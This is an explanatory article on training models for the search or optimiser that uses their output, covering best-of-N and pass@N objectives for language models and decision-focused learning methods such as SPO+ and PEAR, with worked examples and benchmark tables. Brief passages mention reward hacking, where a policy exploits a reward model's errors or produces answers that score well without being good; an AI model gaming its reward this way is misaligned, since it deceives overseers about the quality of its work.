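# Training models for the search and selection that will use them

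## What does it mean to train a model for the search that will use it?

Selection-aware training means training a machine-learning model for the quality of the final output when another procedure turns the model's output into what people use. For example, a language model may answer the same question sixteen times while a second program keeps the best answer, or a forecasting model may supply travel times to a route planner that shows the driver only the route. The usual practice is to train the model as if its raw output were the end product and add the search or planner afterwards. Selection-aware training includes that later step in the training objective.

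For predictors that feed an optimiser, the idea is called decision-focused learning. For models that write programs or text, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) traces it to a 2018 paper on program synthesis, which maximised the expected reward of the best program among several samples. The idea has attracted recent interest because repeated sampling is now an ordinary way to use a language model. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on techniques of this kind, which spend extra computation on a single query.

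### The parts of the procedure

A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. For the question "17 × 24", a policy might produce 408 with probability 0.7, 398 with probability 0.2 and something else the rest of the time. π(y|x) usually denotes the policy's probability of output y on input x. The *selection procedure* is whatever turns raw outputs into the one someone uses. The *selector* is the part of that procedure that scores or picks outputs. For a programming task, the selector may be a unit test, a small program that checks whether the code returns the right results.

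A *reward model* is a selector that predicts how good people would judge an answer to be. It might give a gracious letter of apology 0.8 and a curt one 0.3. A *verifier* estimates whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing the last line of a calculation with a known result. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) uses "verifier" for both, but the distinction is useful because an answer people rate highly can still be wrong.

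*Best-of-N* draws N answers and keeps the one that the selector scores highest. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, so a policy that solves a puzzle once in ten attempts on average has a pass@1 of 0.1 and a pass@10 of about 0.65. Pass@N is a measurement rather than a procedure, because it doesn't specify how to find the correct answer among the N. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two coincide when the verifier is the true scoring function.

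*Majority vote* draws N answers and returns the most common one, so the samples 408, 398, 408, 408 and 418 yield 408. It needs no separate scoring model, but it needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than letter writing. *Tree search* selects among partial answers. For example, the model proposes several next steps for a half-finished proof, a verifier scores them, and the search continues from the most promising one.

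An agent, a model that acts over many steps, adds another layer called the *harness*, which is the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by what it controls, such as what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the run may stop. A coding harness might feed the error messages from a failed test back to the model and allow three retries. One model can run in several harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an update to the company's own Codex harness and quotes a customer who was putting the model into the harness of Devin, another coding agent, on launch day.

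### What ordinary training optimises

*Supervised fine-tuning* takes example answers written by people or other models and raises the probability the policy gives each one. *Reinforcement learning* needs no example answers. The policy produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the update makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that switches at random at first, earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier and applies to a whole answer.

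Language models enter reinforcement learning with many abilities already in place, so developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy. The objective becomes

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

Here R is the reward, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability to outputs that are rare under the reference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains that the penalty is there because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

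Both methods grade one output drawn from π. In deployment the user receives a draw from a different distribution. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, describe the selection procedure as an operator T, which takes the policy and some settings (such as N) and returns a new distribution T(π). The two objectives then differ in a single place:

ordinary training: maximise E[R(x, y)] with y drawn from π

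selection-aware training: maximise E[R(x, y)] with y drawn from T(π)

For best-of-N with a perfect verifier, T has a simple form. Let f be the probability that one answer is wrong. The procedure returns a wrong answer only when all N are wrong, which happens with probability f^N. The correct answers together have probability 1 − f^N, in the same proportions as before. With N = 4, the policy that gets 17 × 24 right with probability 0.7 becomes a system that gets it right with probability 0.992.

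Written in terms of the chance of success p = 1 − f, and with independent attempts, this is the formula for pass@N:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For large N the curve is steep where p is small and almost flat where p is large, and so two models can change places as N grows. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves them with chances 0.95 and 0.02, model B with chances 0.5 and 0.2. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

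| Attempts (N) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.764 |
| 16 | 0.638 | 0.986 |

A is clearly better than B with one attempt but already worse with two. Extra attempts add almost nothing to A's success rate on the easy problem, and sixteen attempts raise its rate on the hard one only from 0.02 to 0.28, while raising B's from 0.2 to 0.97. (The formula must be applied to each problem separately. Applying it to A's average of 0.485 would wrongly give a pass@16 of nearly 1.) A developer who chooses by single-answer accuracy will pick A, even if the deployed system makes sixteen attempts per problem and B would fail far less often.

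This trade is not mathematically necessary. A model with chances 0.95 and 0.2 would beat both A and B at every N, and training that raises p on every problem also raises pass@N for every N. The mismatch matters when effort spent on one problem comes at the expense of another, or when training narrows the range of the model's answers.

Which model is better also depends on T. Under majority vote with many samples, B gets the second problem right only if its wrong answers are scattered. If a single wrong answer has probability 0.3, more votes make B less likely to be right. Ousherovitch and Tewari observe that a correct answer with probability 0.35 probably wins the vote when the most common wrong answer has 0.1, but ordinary training still treats 0.35 as a large error and pushes it towards 1. For graded rewards, Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, describe the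 mismatch as one between the mean and the upper tail, because ordinary training raises the average sample and best-of-N depends on the rare excellent one. For example, a policy whose letters always score 6 out of 10 has a better mean than one whose letters score 3 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, which averages 3.7. With best-of-16, the second policy averages about 8.7 and the first still scores 6.

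Real models sometimes behave like A and B. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, compares the open model Qwen3-14B before and after such training. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 through pass@16 rose by about 4.8, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction at 256 attempts, where a trained model scored 66.8% and its base model scored 68.3%.

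Other results are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 1,024 answers per question on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model solved 25 of the 30 questions from 2024 at least once, down from 27, and 25 of the 30 from 2025, up from 23. The base model had solved one of the two lost questions three times in 1,024 tries and the other only once, so luck may explain a good part of such differences. The objectives are certainly mismatched, but how much this harms a given model has to be measured.

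### Four ways to respond

The easiest approach is to train for single answers, ignoring the procedure, and choose N or the harness later. The same model can then be used with every procedure, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but this approach gives up whatever model B would have gained.

A developer can instead simulate the procedure in training. At each step the model produces N answers, and the reward depends on what the selector keeps. This works for any procedure that can be run, even a harness that can't be written as a formula, but it takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues argue that it is often impractical to draw as many answers for every training prompt as deployment will use. Their own method draws far fewer and extrapolates to the top of the distribution.

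Another option is to differentiate through the procedure, that is, to compute how T(π) changes with the model's parameters and follow that slope. The obstacle is the *argmax*, the operation that picks the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose three answers score 0.71, 0.69 and 0.40. If a small change in the parameters raises the second score to 0.70, the first answer still wins and the output stays the same, so the slope is zero. When the second score passes 0.71, the output jumps, and the slope is undefined at that point. Ordinary training needs a gradient that shows which small change would help, and the argmax doesn't provide one. A route planner causes the same problem, because slightly different travel times usually leave the chosen route unchanged.

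A smooth approximation can replace the hard choice, but Chow and colleagues warn that such operators introduce error and require far more computation. For sampling procedures, it is neater to differentiate the probability of ending up with a given answer than to approximate the choice. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is smooth in p, and Ousherovitch and Tewari use this to reweight the gradient of each training example. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their version of Mistral-7B trained for 64 attempts had a lower pass@1 than the ordinary one (13.5% against 15.8%) and a higher pass@64 (67.6% against 59.8%), much as in the two-model example. Simulation avoids the argmax in a similar way, because reinforcement learning uses the gradient of the probability of each sampled answer and can treat the selector as a black box that returns a number.

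The last response is to distil the search procedure into the model. The developer runs the search during training, keeps the best outputs, and trains the model to produce them at the first attempt, so that it no longer needs the search. Rejection sampling is the simplest version. As Lambert describes it, the developer draws 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the best. A method called BoNBoN fits the model to the whole best-of-N distribution, so that a single sample can replace the best of N.

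Distillation trains a model to do without the search, while simulation and differentiation prepare it to work with one. If distillation worked perfectly, the other two would be pointless, since a model that reproduced B's best-of-16 results in a single attempt would score 0.99 on the test above with a sixteenth of the compute. It is unlikely to work perfectly on new problems, because best-of-16 uses a verifier to identify which of the sixteen answers is right. The policy did not have that information, and a model that answers once has to do without it.

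A model trained for one search procedure T may do worse when the procedure changes, and harnesses and sampling budgets change often. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a larger N in best-of-N increases the risk of reward hacking (answers that score well without being good). Training for a flawed selector can add to this risk by teaching the model to produce such answers more often.

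## How is a predictor trained through an optimiser?

In decision-focused learning, the selection procedure is an *optimiser*, a program that finds the decision that minimises a quantity, such as total travel time, within a set of constraints. The route planner's constraints come from the map, and a model predicts the travel times from *features* such as the weather and the hour.

One round of training has five steps:

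1. The model h takes the features x and produces predicted costs ĉ = h(x), one for each road.
2. The optimiser finds w*(ĉ), the decision that would be cheapest if the predictions were right. For a route, w has a 1 for each road the driver takes and a 0 for every other road.
3. The true costs c come from historical data. The decision really costs c·w*(ĉ), the sum of the true costs along the route.
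4. Subtracting c·w*(c), the cost of the best decision in hindsight, gives the regret.
5. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce the regret.

Two-stage training adjusts the predictor's parameters to bring ĉ closer to c, usually by minimising the squared error, and runs the optimiser only after training ends.

### A better fit and a worse road

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, uses two roads to show how these approaches can disagree. One road always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature x, and the best choice of road changes at about x = 1. A least-squares line (the straight line with the smallest squared error) puts the change at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong road when x is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the change in the right place, so decisions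 based on it are nearly optimal.

Four invented days of data are enough to reproduce the effect. The least-squares line for them is 3.06 − 0.52x, and the competing line is 1.2 − 0.2x.

| x | True cost of variable road | Least-squares prediction | Road chosen | Rival prediction | Road chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.06 | fixed | 1.2 | fixed |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.02 | fixed (wrong) | 0.8 | variable |
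| 4 | 0.6 | 0.98 | variable | 0.4 | variable |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.06 | variable | 0.0 | variable |

The rival line's total squared error is 8.24, almost three times the 2.95 of the least-squares line, but it picks the right road every day. The data follow a curve, so any straight line must be wrong somewhere. Least squares keeps the error small on the day with x = 0, when the variable road was so expensive that almost any prediction would have led to the right choice. This leaves a larger error at x = 2, where the choice was close.

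A perfect prediction would give a perfect decision, so the two aims conflict only when some error is unavoidable. Liu also shows that the regret is at most the prediction error times the diameter of the set of possible decisions. Two-stage training therefore works well when the predictions are very accurate.

### The decision loss and its missing gradient

The regret of a single prediction, as a function of ĉ and c, is the *decision loss*:

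ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) introduced the SPO loss in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. It is the true cost of the decision made from the prediction minus the true cost of the best decision. On the day with x = 2, the true costs are (1, 0.8). The least-squares prediction leads to w = (1, 0), the fixed road, but the best decision is (0, 1), so the loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

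The definition has to handle ties. If every predicted cost is zero, all routes look equally good, and breaking ties in the model's favour would give zero loss to a model that always predicts zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the optimiser picks the worst of the tied decisions.

Route planning is a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are linear. The possible decisions form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and at least one corner is always among the cheapest points. Liu's tutorial illustrates the decision loss by grouping all possible cost vectors by their cheapest corner. The vectors in each group form a cone, because doubling every cost doesn't change which corner is cheapest. With two roads, the costs are points in a plane, and the diagonal where both roads cost the same separates the two cones.

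As with any argmax, the gradient is zero wherever the decision stays the same (here, everywhere inside a cone) and doesn't exist at the boundaries. On the day with x = 2, the loss is 0.2 whether the model predicts 2.02, 1.5 or 1.01 for the variable road, and it drops to zero at 0.99. Averaging the loss over many training days doesn't help, because the average is also piecewise constant. Problems with whole-number decisions behave the same way, since they too have a finite list of candidate solutions.

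The cones also explain why the size of a prediction error is a poor guide to how much it worsens the decision. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a knapsack that holds only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. The predictions (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) have the same squared error, but the optimiser still selects the better item with the first and loses 0.5 by selecting the worse item with the second.

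Elmachtoub and Grigas show that ordinary two-class classification is a special case of minimising the decision loss. Finding the exact minimum without gradients is therefore at least as hard as minimising the number of classification errors, which is intractable in many cases. Most work on decision-focused learning has instead looked for a usable gradient.

### Replacing the loss: SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the decision loss with a *surrogate*, a function that is easier to minimise and never lies below the original. Write z*(ĉ) for the lowest total cost under ĉ. The decision w*(ĉ) achieves this cost by definition, so subtracting 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) and adding 2z*(ĉ) changes nothing:

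ℓ(ĉ, c) = (c − 2ĉ)·w*(ĉ) + 2z*(ĉ) − z*(c)

Two substitutions then produce an upper bound. In the first term, the maximum over all feasible decisions w takes the place of the value at w*(ĉ). In the second, the cost under ĉ of the truly best decision, ĉ·w*(c), takes the place of the minimum z*(ĉ). The result is the SPO+ loss:

ℓ_SPO+(ĉ, c) = max_w (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − z*(c)

The factor 2 is a convention that amounts to choosing a scale for the predictions. SPO+ is convex in ĉ, which means that it has no false minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. It has corners, but a *subgradient*, which serves the same purpose as a gradient there, is easy to compute:

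2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c))

The training algorithm thus runs the optimiser on the altered costs 2ĉ − c and compares the answer with the best decision. For the day with x = 2, let p be the predicted cost of the variable road; the fixed road is known to cost 1. SPO+ then simplifies to max(0, 2p − 1.8). At p = 2.02 its slope is 2, so gradient descent lowers the prediction, as it should. The descent stops at p = 0.9 rather than at 1, which leaves a small margin of safety. SPO+ has the same shape here as the hinge loss that support vector machines use for classification, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the two losses are identical in the two-class case.

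SPO+ isn't flat where the decision is wrong. The downside is that a few days with wildly wrong predictions can have a large influence on training, much as they do with squared error. For example, a prediction of 3 has an SPO+ loss of 4.2 and a prediction of 2.02 has a loss of 2.24, although both lead to the same road and the same regret of 0.2. Elmachtoub and Grigas, and later Liu and Grigas in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021), proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss under certain conditions.

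The method must run the optimiser for every training example in every pass through the data, which is slow for hard whole-number problems. The survey by Mandi and colleagues describes two remedies: solving a *relaxation* that allows fractional decisions, and searching a store of earlier solutions instead of calling the optimiser each time. SPO+ is still in use, and *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses it because the original loss is too hard to minimise.

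### Differentiating the optimiser

Some decisions change smoothly with the predictions. An investor who weighs expected return against risk solves a *quadratic programme*, in which the objective is curved. A slightly higher predicted return for one share slightly increases that share's weight in the portfolio. The derivative of the solution exists and is useful, but the solution usually has no formula to differentiate directly.

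The solution must, however, satisfy a set of equations called the KKT conditions, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. These require the binding constraints to balance the slope of the objective exactly. Differentiating the equations with respect to ĉ gives a system of linear equations for how the decision changes with ĉ. For example, if the problem is to minimise ½w² + ĉw without constraints, the condition is w + ĉ = 0, so the decision w falls by one unit for each unit that ĉ rises.

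Donti, Amos and Kolter trained predictors for quadratic problems in this way in 2017. In the same year, Amos and Kolter published OptNet, which turns the calculation into a *differentiable optimisation layer*, a neural network component that solves an optimisation problem on the forward pass and supplies the derivative of the solution on the backward pass. A later package, cvxpylayers, handles a broad class of convex problems by first translating them into a standard form. Such layers can sit anywhere in a network and work with any loss. SPO+ is more limited because it requires the optimiser to be the last step and the training data to contain the true costs.

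For a linear programme, a layer of this kind would correctly report that the derivative is zero. The usual answer is to *smooth* the problem by adding a small quadratic term, μ‖w‖², to the cost during training. With two roads, the planner then splits the traffic between them, and the share on the first road is

w₁ = ½ + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/(4μ), cut off at 0 and 1

The smoothed planner's output has a slope only while the two predicted costs are within 2μ of each other. On the day with x = 2, they are 1.02 apart, so with μ = 0.1 all the traffic still takes the fixed road and the gradient is still zero. A value of μ above 0.51 would produce a gradient, but it would also change the problem considerably: even with the true costs, the planner would then send about 40% of the traffic down the slower road.

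Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, found that this is a general problem. Smoothing rounds off the jumps between solutions but leaves the regret constant over large regions. They recommend minimising a surrogate such as SPO+ even when a smoothed optimiser is available. Minimising a surrogate with DYS-Net, a fast approximate solver, gave regret comparable to the best existing methods on three types of problem, often in about a third of the training time. The deployed system solves the original problem without smoothing.

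### Adding random noise

Noise can also smooth the decision. The training algorithm adds random numbers to the predicted costs, runs the optimiser several times, and averages the decisions. In the example, suppose the noise in the difference between the two costs has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The optimiser then chooses the variable road about 15% of the time, even though its predicted cost is 1.02 higher than the other road's. If the model lowers that prediction by 0.1, the share rises to about 18%, so training now has a gradient to follow.

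Berthet and colleagues developed this approach in 2020 and combined it with a loss whose gradient is simply the best decision minus the average noisy decision. Here that is (0, 1) − (0.85, 0.15) = (−0.85, 0.85). A gradient descent step therefore raises the predicted cost of the fixed road and lowers that of the variable road, as SPO+ does. This method appears in the benchmarks below as PFYL, short for perturbed Fenchel–Young loss.

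A related method, DBB (differentiation of black-box solvers), shifts the predicted costs by δ times the slope of the loss instead of adding noise. It then runs the optimiser again and uses the difference between the two decisions as its gradient. For regret, that slope is the vector of true costs. If δ is too small, the decision doesn't change and the gradient is zero. On the day with x = 2, this happens for any δ below 5.1.

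These methods treat the optimiser as a black box, so they work with any solver, including specialised ones for scheduling or logic problems. Their weakness is a trade-off in how much noise to use. A lot of noise makes the averaged decision a poor guide to the real one, but with very little, the estimated gradient becomes erratic unless the algorithm draws many samples, and each sample requires another solver run.

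### Projecting the prediction error

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) gives a simple formula for the gradient of the regret when the objective is curved, and its method, PEAR, uses the formula directly. The problem is to minimise φ(w) + ĉ·w under linear constraints, where φ is a known function, such as the risk of a portfolio. H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ, and J is the matrix whose rows are the binding constraints.

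The theorem assumes that φ curves upwards in every direction, that the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, and that every binding inequality has a nonzero Lagrange multiplier. Together, these assumptions ensure that the same constraints stay binding when ĉ changes slightly.

Differentiating the KKT conditions shows that a small change dĉ moves the decision by −P dĉ, where

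P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

Multiplying by P rescales a vector by the curvature and removes whatever would push the decision off a binding constraint. In particular, PJᵀ = 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of the regret is −P(∇φ + c). The KKT conditions also state that ∇φ + ĉ + Jᵀy = 0, where y holds the forces of the constraints, so ∇φ + c equals −(ĉ − c) − Jᵀy. Substituting this gives P(ĉ − c) + PJᵀy, and the second term is zero. What remains is

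gradient of the regret = P(ĉ − c)

The gradient of the squared error is the error vector ĉ − c, up to a constant factor. Training on regret therefore uses the same error vector as ordinary training, after removing the part that can't affect the decision.

For example, suppose a dispatcher splits one unit of freight between two roads, so w₁ + w₂ = 1, and congestion adds ½(w₁² + w₂²) to the cost. Then H is the identity matrix, J is the row (1, 1), and multiplying an error (e₁, e₂) by P gives ½(e₁ − e₂, e₂ − e₁). If the true costs are (1, 0.8) and the predictions are (1.3, 1.5), the error is (0.3, 0.7) and its projection is (−0.2, 0.2).

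Both predictions are too high, so squared-error training lowers both. Training on regret lowers the second but raises the first, moving it further from the truth, because only the difference between the two predictions affects the split. With these predictions, the dispatcher sends 0.6 down the first road, at a true cost of 1.18. The best split sends 0.4 down that road and costs 1.14, so the regret is 0.04. Adding 10 to both predictions would not change the regret.

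If the two predictions differed by more than 1, all the freight would take one road. The rule that no road can carry a negative amount would then also bind, leaving no feasible direction, so P would be zero. So the flat regions of the linear programme reappear at the corners even when the objective is curved.

For linear programmes, Lee and colleagues add a quadratic term, (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.1, and put back a little of the component that the projection removed. They scale this addition to a tenth of the length of the projected gradient, so it can supplement a weak gradient but not one that is exactly zero. With these changes, PEAR no longer follows the exact regret gradient of the original problem. But it is fast, because each training example needs only one run of the solver and a system of equations with one row per binding constraint.

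### How the methods compare

Lee and colleagues tested PEAR on a standard shortest-path benchmark. The map is a grid of 5 × 5 points with 40 roads, and a route runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. The predictor is linear and uses five features. The true cost of a road is ((s + 3)/3.5)^d + 1, where s is a scaled sum of some of the features and d is the degree. At degree 2, an increase in s from 0 to 2 raises the cost from 1.7 to 3.0. At degree 8, it raises the cost from 1.3 to 18.3, along a curve that no straight line fits. The linear predictor is therefore more badly misspecified at higher degrees.

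Each run used 1,000 training examples, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Regret in the table is a percentage of the lowest possible cost. LAVA, a recent method, avoids running the solver during training by comparing the best corner with its neighbours, which it computes in advance.

| Method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Training time (seconds) |
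| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.135 | 1.967 | 6.561 | 15.428 | 6–9 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 0.761 | 2.281 | 4.403 | 42–49 |
| PFYL | 0.177 | 0.946 | 2.435 | 5.236 | 48–75 |
| DBB | 0.509 | 2.131 | 7.003 | 14.828 | 85–139 |
| LAVA | 0.104 | 0.851 | 2.483 | 6.189 | 38–45 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 0.774 | 2.138 | 4.246 | 24–38 |

At degree 2 the squared error is nearly as good as anything else, and it trains several times faster. At degree 8 its routes cost 15.4% more than the best ones, against 4.4% for SPO+ and 4.2% for PEAR. The difference between SPO+ and PEAR is tiny compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of more than one percentage point for each. DBB did little better than squared error at degree 8 and worse at the other degrees, so a method isn't good merely because it aims at regret. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the costs by random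 factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the regrets at degree 8 rose to 20.7% for squared error, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for PEAR. (All these tests keep the constraints from training, and the ranking changes when the constraints do.)

PEAR's lead is clearer on the second benchmark, a knapsack problem with 100 items and room for half their total weight:

| Method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Training time (seconds) |
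| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.350 | 0.922 | 1.717 | 2.285 | 99–423 |
| SPO+ | 0.291 | 0.381 | 0.608 | 0.763 | 600 (the limit) |
| LAVA | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.820 | 1.351 | 183–600 |
| PEAR | 0.287 | 0.315 | 0.388 | 0.437 | 262–568 |

PEAR took 568, 305, 262 and 272 seconds at the four degrees. SPO+ hit the ten-minute limit every time, so its regret was measured before training had finished. PEAR also had an easier task, because it trained on the relaxation that allows fractions of items, while SPO+ had to solve the whole-number problem. According to the survey by Mandi and colleagues, SPO+ trained much faster on relaxations in earlier experiments, with no significant change in regret. The knapsack results are therefore good evidence that PEAR is quick, but weaker evidence that its gradient is better.

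The amount of smoothing also matters. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised PEAR's shortest-path regret at degree 8 from 4.2% to 9.4%, and with λ = 0.5 it was 5.0%, slightly worse than SPO+. The default of 0.1 was the best of the five values that Lee and colleagues tried on this benchmark, so some of PEAR's small lead may come from a lucky or well-tuned setting. Putting back part of the removed component made almost no difference to the shortest-path result at degree 8. This is surprising because Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues found direct training on smoothed regret ineffective. Weak smoothing may explain part of the disagreement. The losses also differ, because Lee and colleagues count the quadratic term as part of the regret.

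On real data the differences are harder to separate from chance. For a choice among building investments, regret was 0.51% for PEAR, 0.72% for SPO+ and 1.22% for squared error, with standard deviations above half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues also trained a model to pick portfolios from the S&P 100, a quadratic problem to which their theorem applies without added smoothing. Regret was 85.4% for PEAR, 87.9% for an OptNet layer, 87.4% for cvxpylayers and 90.8% for squared error, and the first three varied by about seven points between seeds. PEAR, OptNet and cvxpylayers should compute the same gradient in exact arithmetic, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the two older layers become unstable when a constraint is close to binding. The difference in speed is more convincing. PEAR took 122 seconds, OptNet 148 and cvxpylayers 322.

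### What happens to the predictions

A model trained on regret may not give usable forecasts. In the two-road example, the rival line predicted a cost of 1.2 on a day when the true cost was 4. In the knapsack benchmark at degree 4, PEAR made the best decisions of the three methods, but its mean squared error was 12.95, against 5.82 for SPO+ and 2.67 for ordinary training. Such errors are harmless if only the optimiser uses the predictions, but they are a problem if a planner also shows drivers their arrival times.

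Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, observed the same drift on a shortest-path problem, where predictions from SPO+ and PFYL had a very different distribution from the real costs. They start with an ordinary accurate model and train a second network to adjust its predictions so that they lead to better decisions. The second network can change each prediction by at most a set percentage. With a limit of 10%, a predicted travel time of 20 minutes can only move to between 18 and 22. Because the first model stays unchanged, decision-focused training also becomes possible for models without gradients, such as decision trees.

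## When does training for decisions beat training for accuracy?

Decision-focused learning helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship in the data. When some setting does match it, two-stage training usually reaches the same regret with less data. Several theorems formalize this under different assumptions about the costs, the constraints and the amount of data.

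### From prediction error to regret

The simplest result is Liu's bound on the regret, the prediction error times the diameter of the set of possible decisions. Its proof takes three lines:

c·(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)) = (c − ĉ)·(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)) + ĉ·(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c))

≤ (c − ĉ)·(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c))

≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ · ‖w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)‖

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantity. The second drops a term that can't be positive, because w\*(ĉ) minimizes the objective under ĉ. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The last factor is the distance between two possible decisions, so it is at most the diameter.

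A perfect prediction therefore has zero regret, but an imperfect one can too. When the rival line in the two-road example predicted 1.2 instead of 4, the bound on regret was about 4 (the diameter is √2 ≈ 1.41). The actual regret was zero because the predicted and true costs lie in the same cone.

The decision stays correct if the prediction error is smaller than the distance from the predicted costs to the nearest boundary between cones. If the predicted costs are 1 and 0.4, that distance is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42.

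Real costs also vary for reasons that no feature predicts. Suppose the variable road costs 0.2 or 1.4 with equal probability and the fixed road always costs 1. The variable road is the better choice on average, but on half the days it costs 0.4 more than the fixed road. No predictor can remove the resulting average regret of 0.2. The theorems below therefore measure regret against the best decision for someone who knows the probabilities but not the day's outcome. When the cost is linear, that person needs only the mean cost of each road.

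### What generalisation bounds can and can't settle

A model's regret on its training data tends to be lower than its regret on new data, because training selects a model that happens to suit the examples. A generalisation bound limits the difference. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, proved one for the decision loss. For linear predictors and a linear programme, with probability at least 1 − δ,

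true regret ≤ training regret + 2ω√(2dp·log(nK²)/n) + ω√(log(1/δ)/2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of costs to predict, p the number of features, K the number of corners of the feasible set, and ω the largest regret that any decision could have. Regret in this formula is measured in hindsight. The product dp limits how many different patterns of decisions the linear predictors can produce. For other predictors, the Natarajan dimension replaces dp.

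K enters only through its logarithm, which is essential for route planning because the number of routes grows so quickly with the size of the grid. A 5 × 5 grid of points has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners and a 20 × 20 grid has about 35 billion, but the natural logarithm rises only from 4.2 to 24.3.

Even so, the bound is very loose. For the shortest-path benchmark in the previous section, with 40 roads, five features and 1,000 examples, it allows the true regret to exceed the training regret by about 5ω. Regret can never exceed ω, so the bound is useless here. Reducing the allowed difference to 0.1ω would take nearly four million examples.

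El Balghiti and colleagues prove better bounds when the feasible set has a curved boundary, like a disc. The best decision then moves gradually as the prediction changes, except when the predicted costs are close to zero. On a set with flat sides and corners, such as the set of routes, the best decision can jump from one corner to another. For curved sets and suitably constrained linear predictors, the bound need not grow with the number of features.

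None of these bounds can show which training method is better, because they hold for every predictor in the family at once, including the one that two-stage training would choose.

### Close calls and fast rates

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the two methods using a condition on how often the best two choices are nearly tied. Let Δ(x) be the difference in expected cost between the best corner and the next best one when the features are x. The paper's margin condition is that the probability that Δ(x) is positive but smaller than δ is at most a constant times δ^α. A large α means that near ties are rare. When the expected costs are linear in the features, α is typically 1, so halving δ halves the upper limit on this probability.

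In two-stage training, if the prediction error is about ε, the optimiser makes mistakes only where Δ is smaller than about ε, which happens with probability about ε^α. Each mistake adds at most about ε to the regret, so the average regret is roughly ε · ε^α. For a simple model of the right form, ε shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the regret shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/2). For decision-focused training, Hu and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), apart from logarithmic factors.

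| α | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret | Data needed for a tenth of the regret (two-stage / decision-focused) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) | 100 times / 100 times |
| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−0.67) | 10 times / 32 times |
| 2 | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.75) | 5 times / 22 times |

These rates assume that the model family contains the true relationship, that ties between decisions almost never happen, and that a model with a small average error also has a small error at nearly every x. The decision-focused method in the theorem minimises the training regret directly, not a surrogate such as SPO+. Hu and colleagues also show that no method can have a better worst-case rate than this one if it assumes only that the family of decision rules contains the best one.

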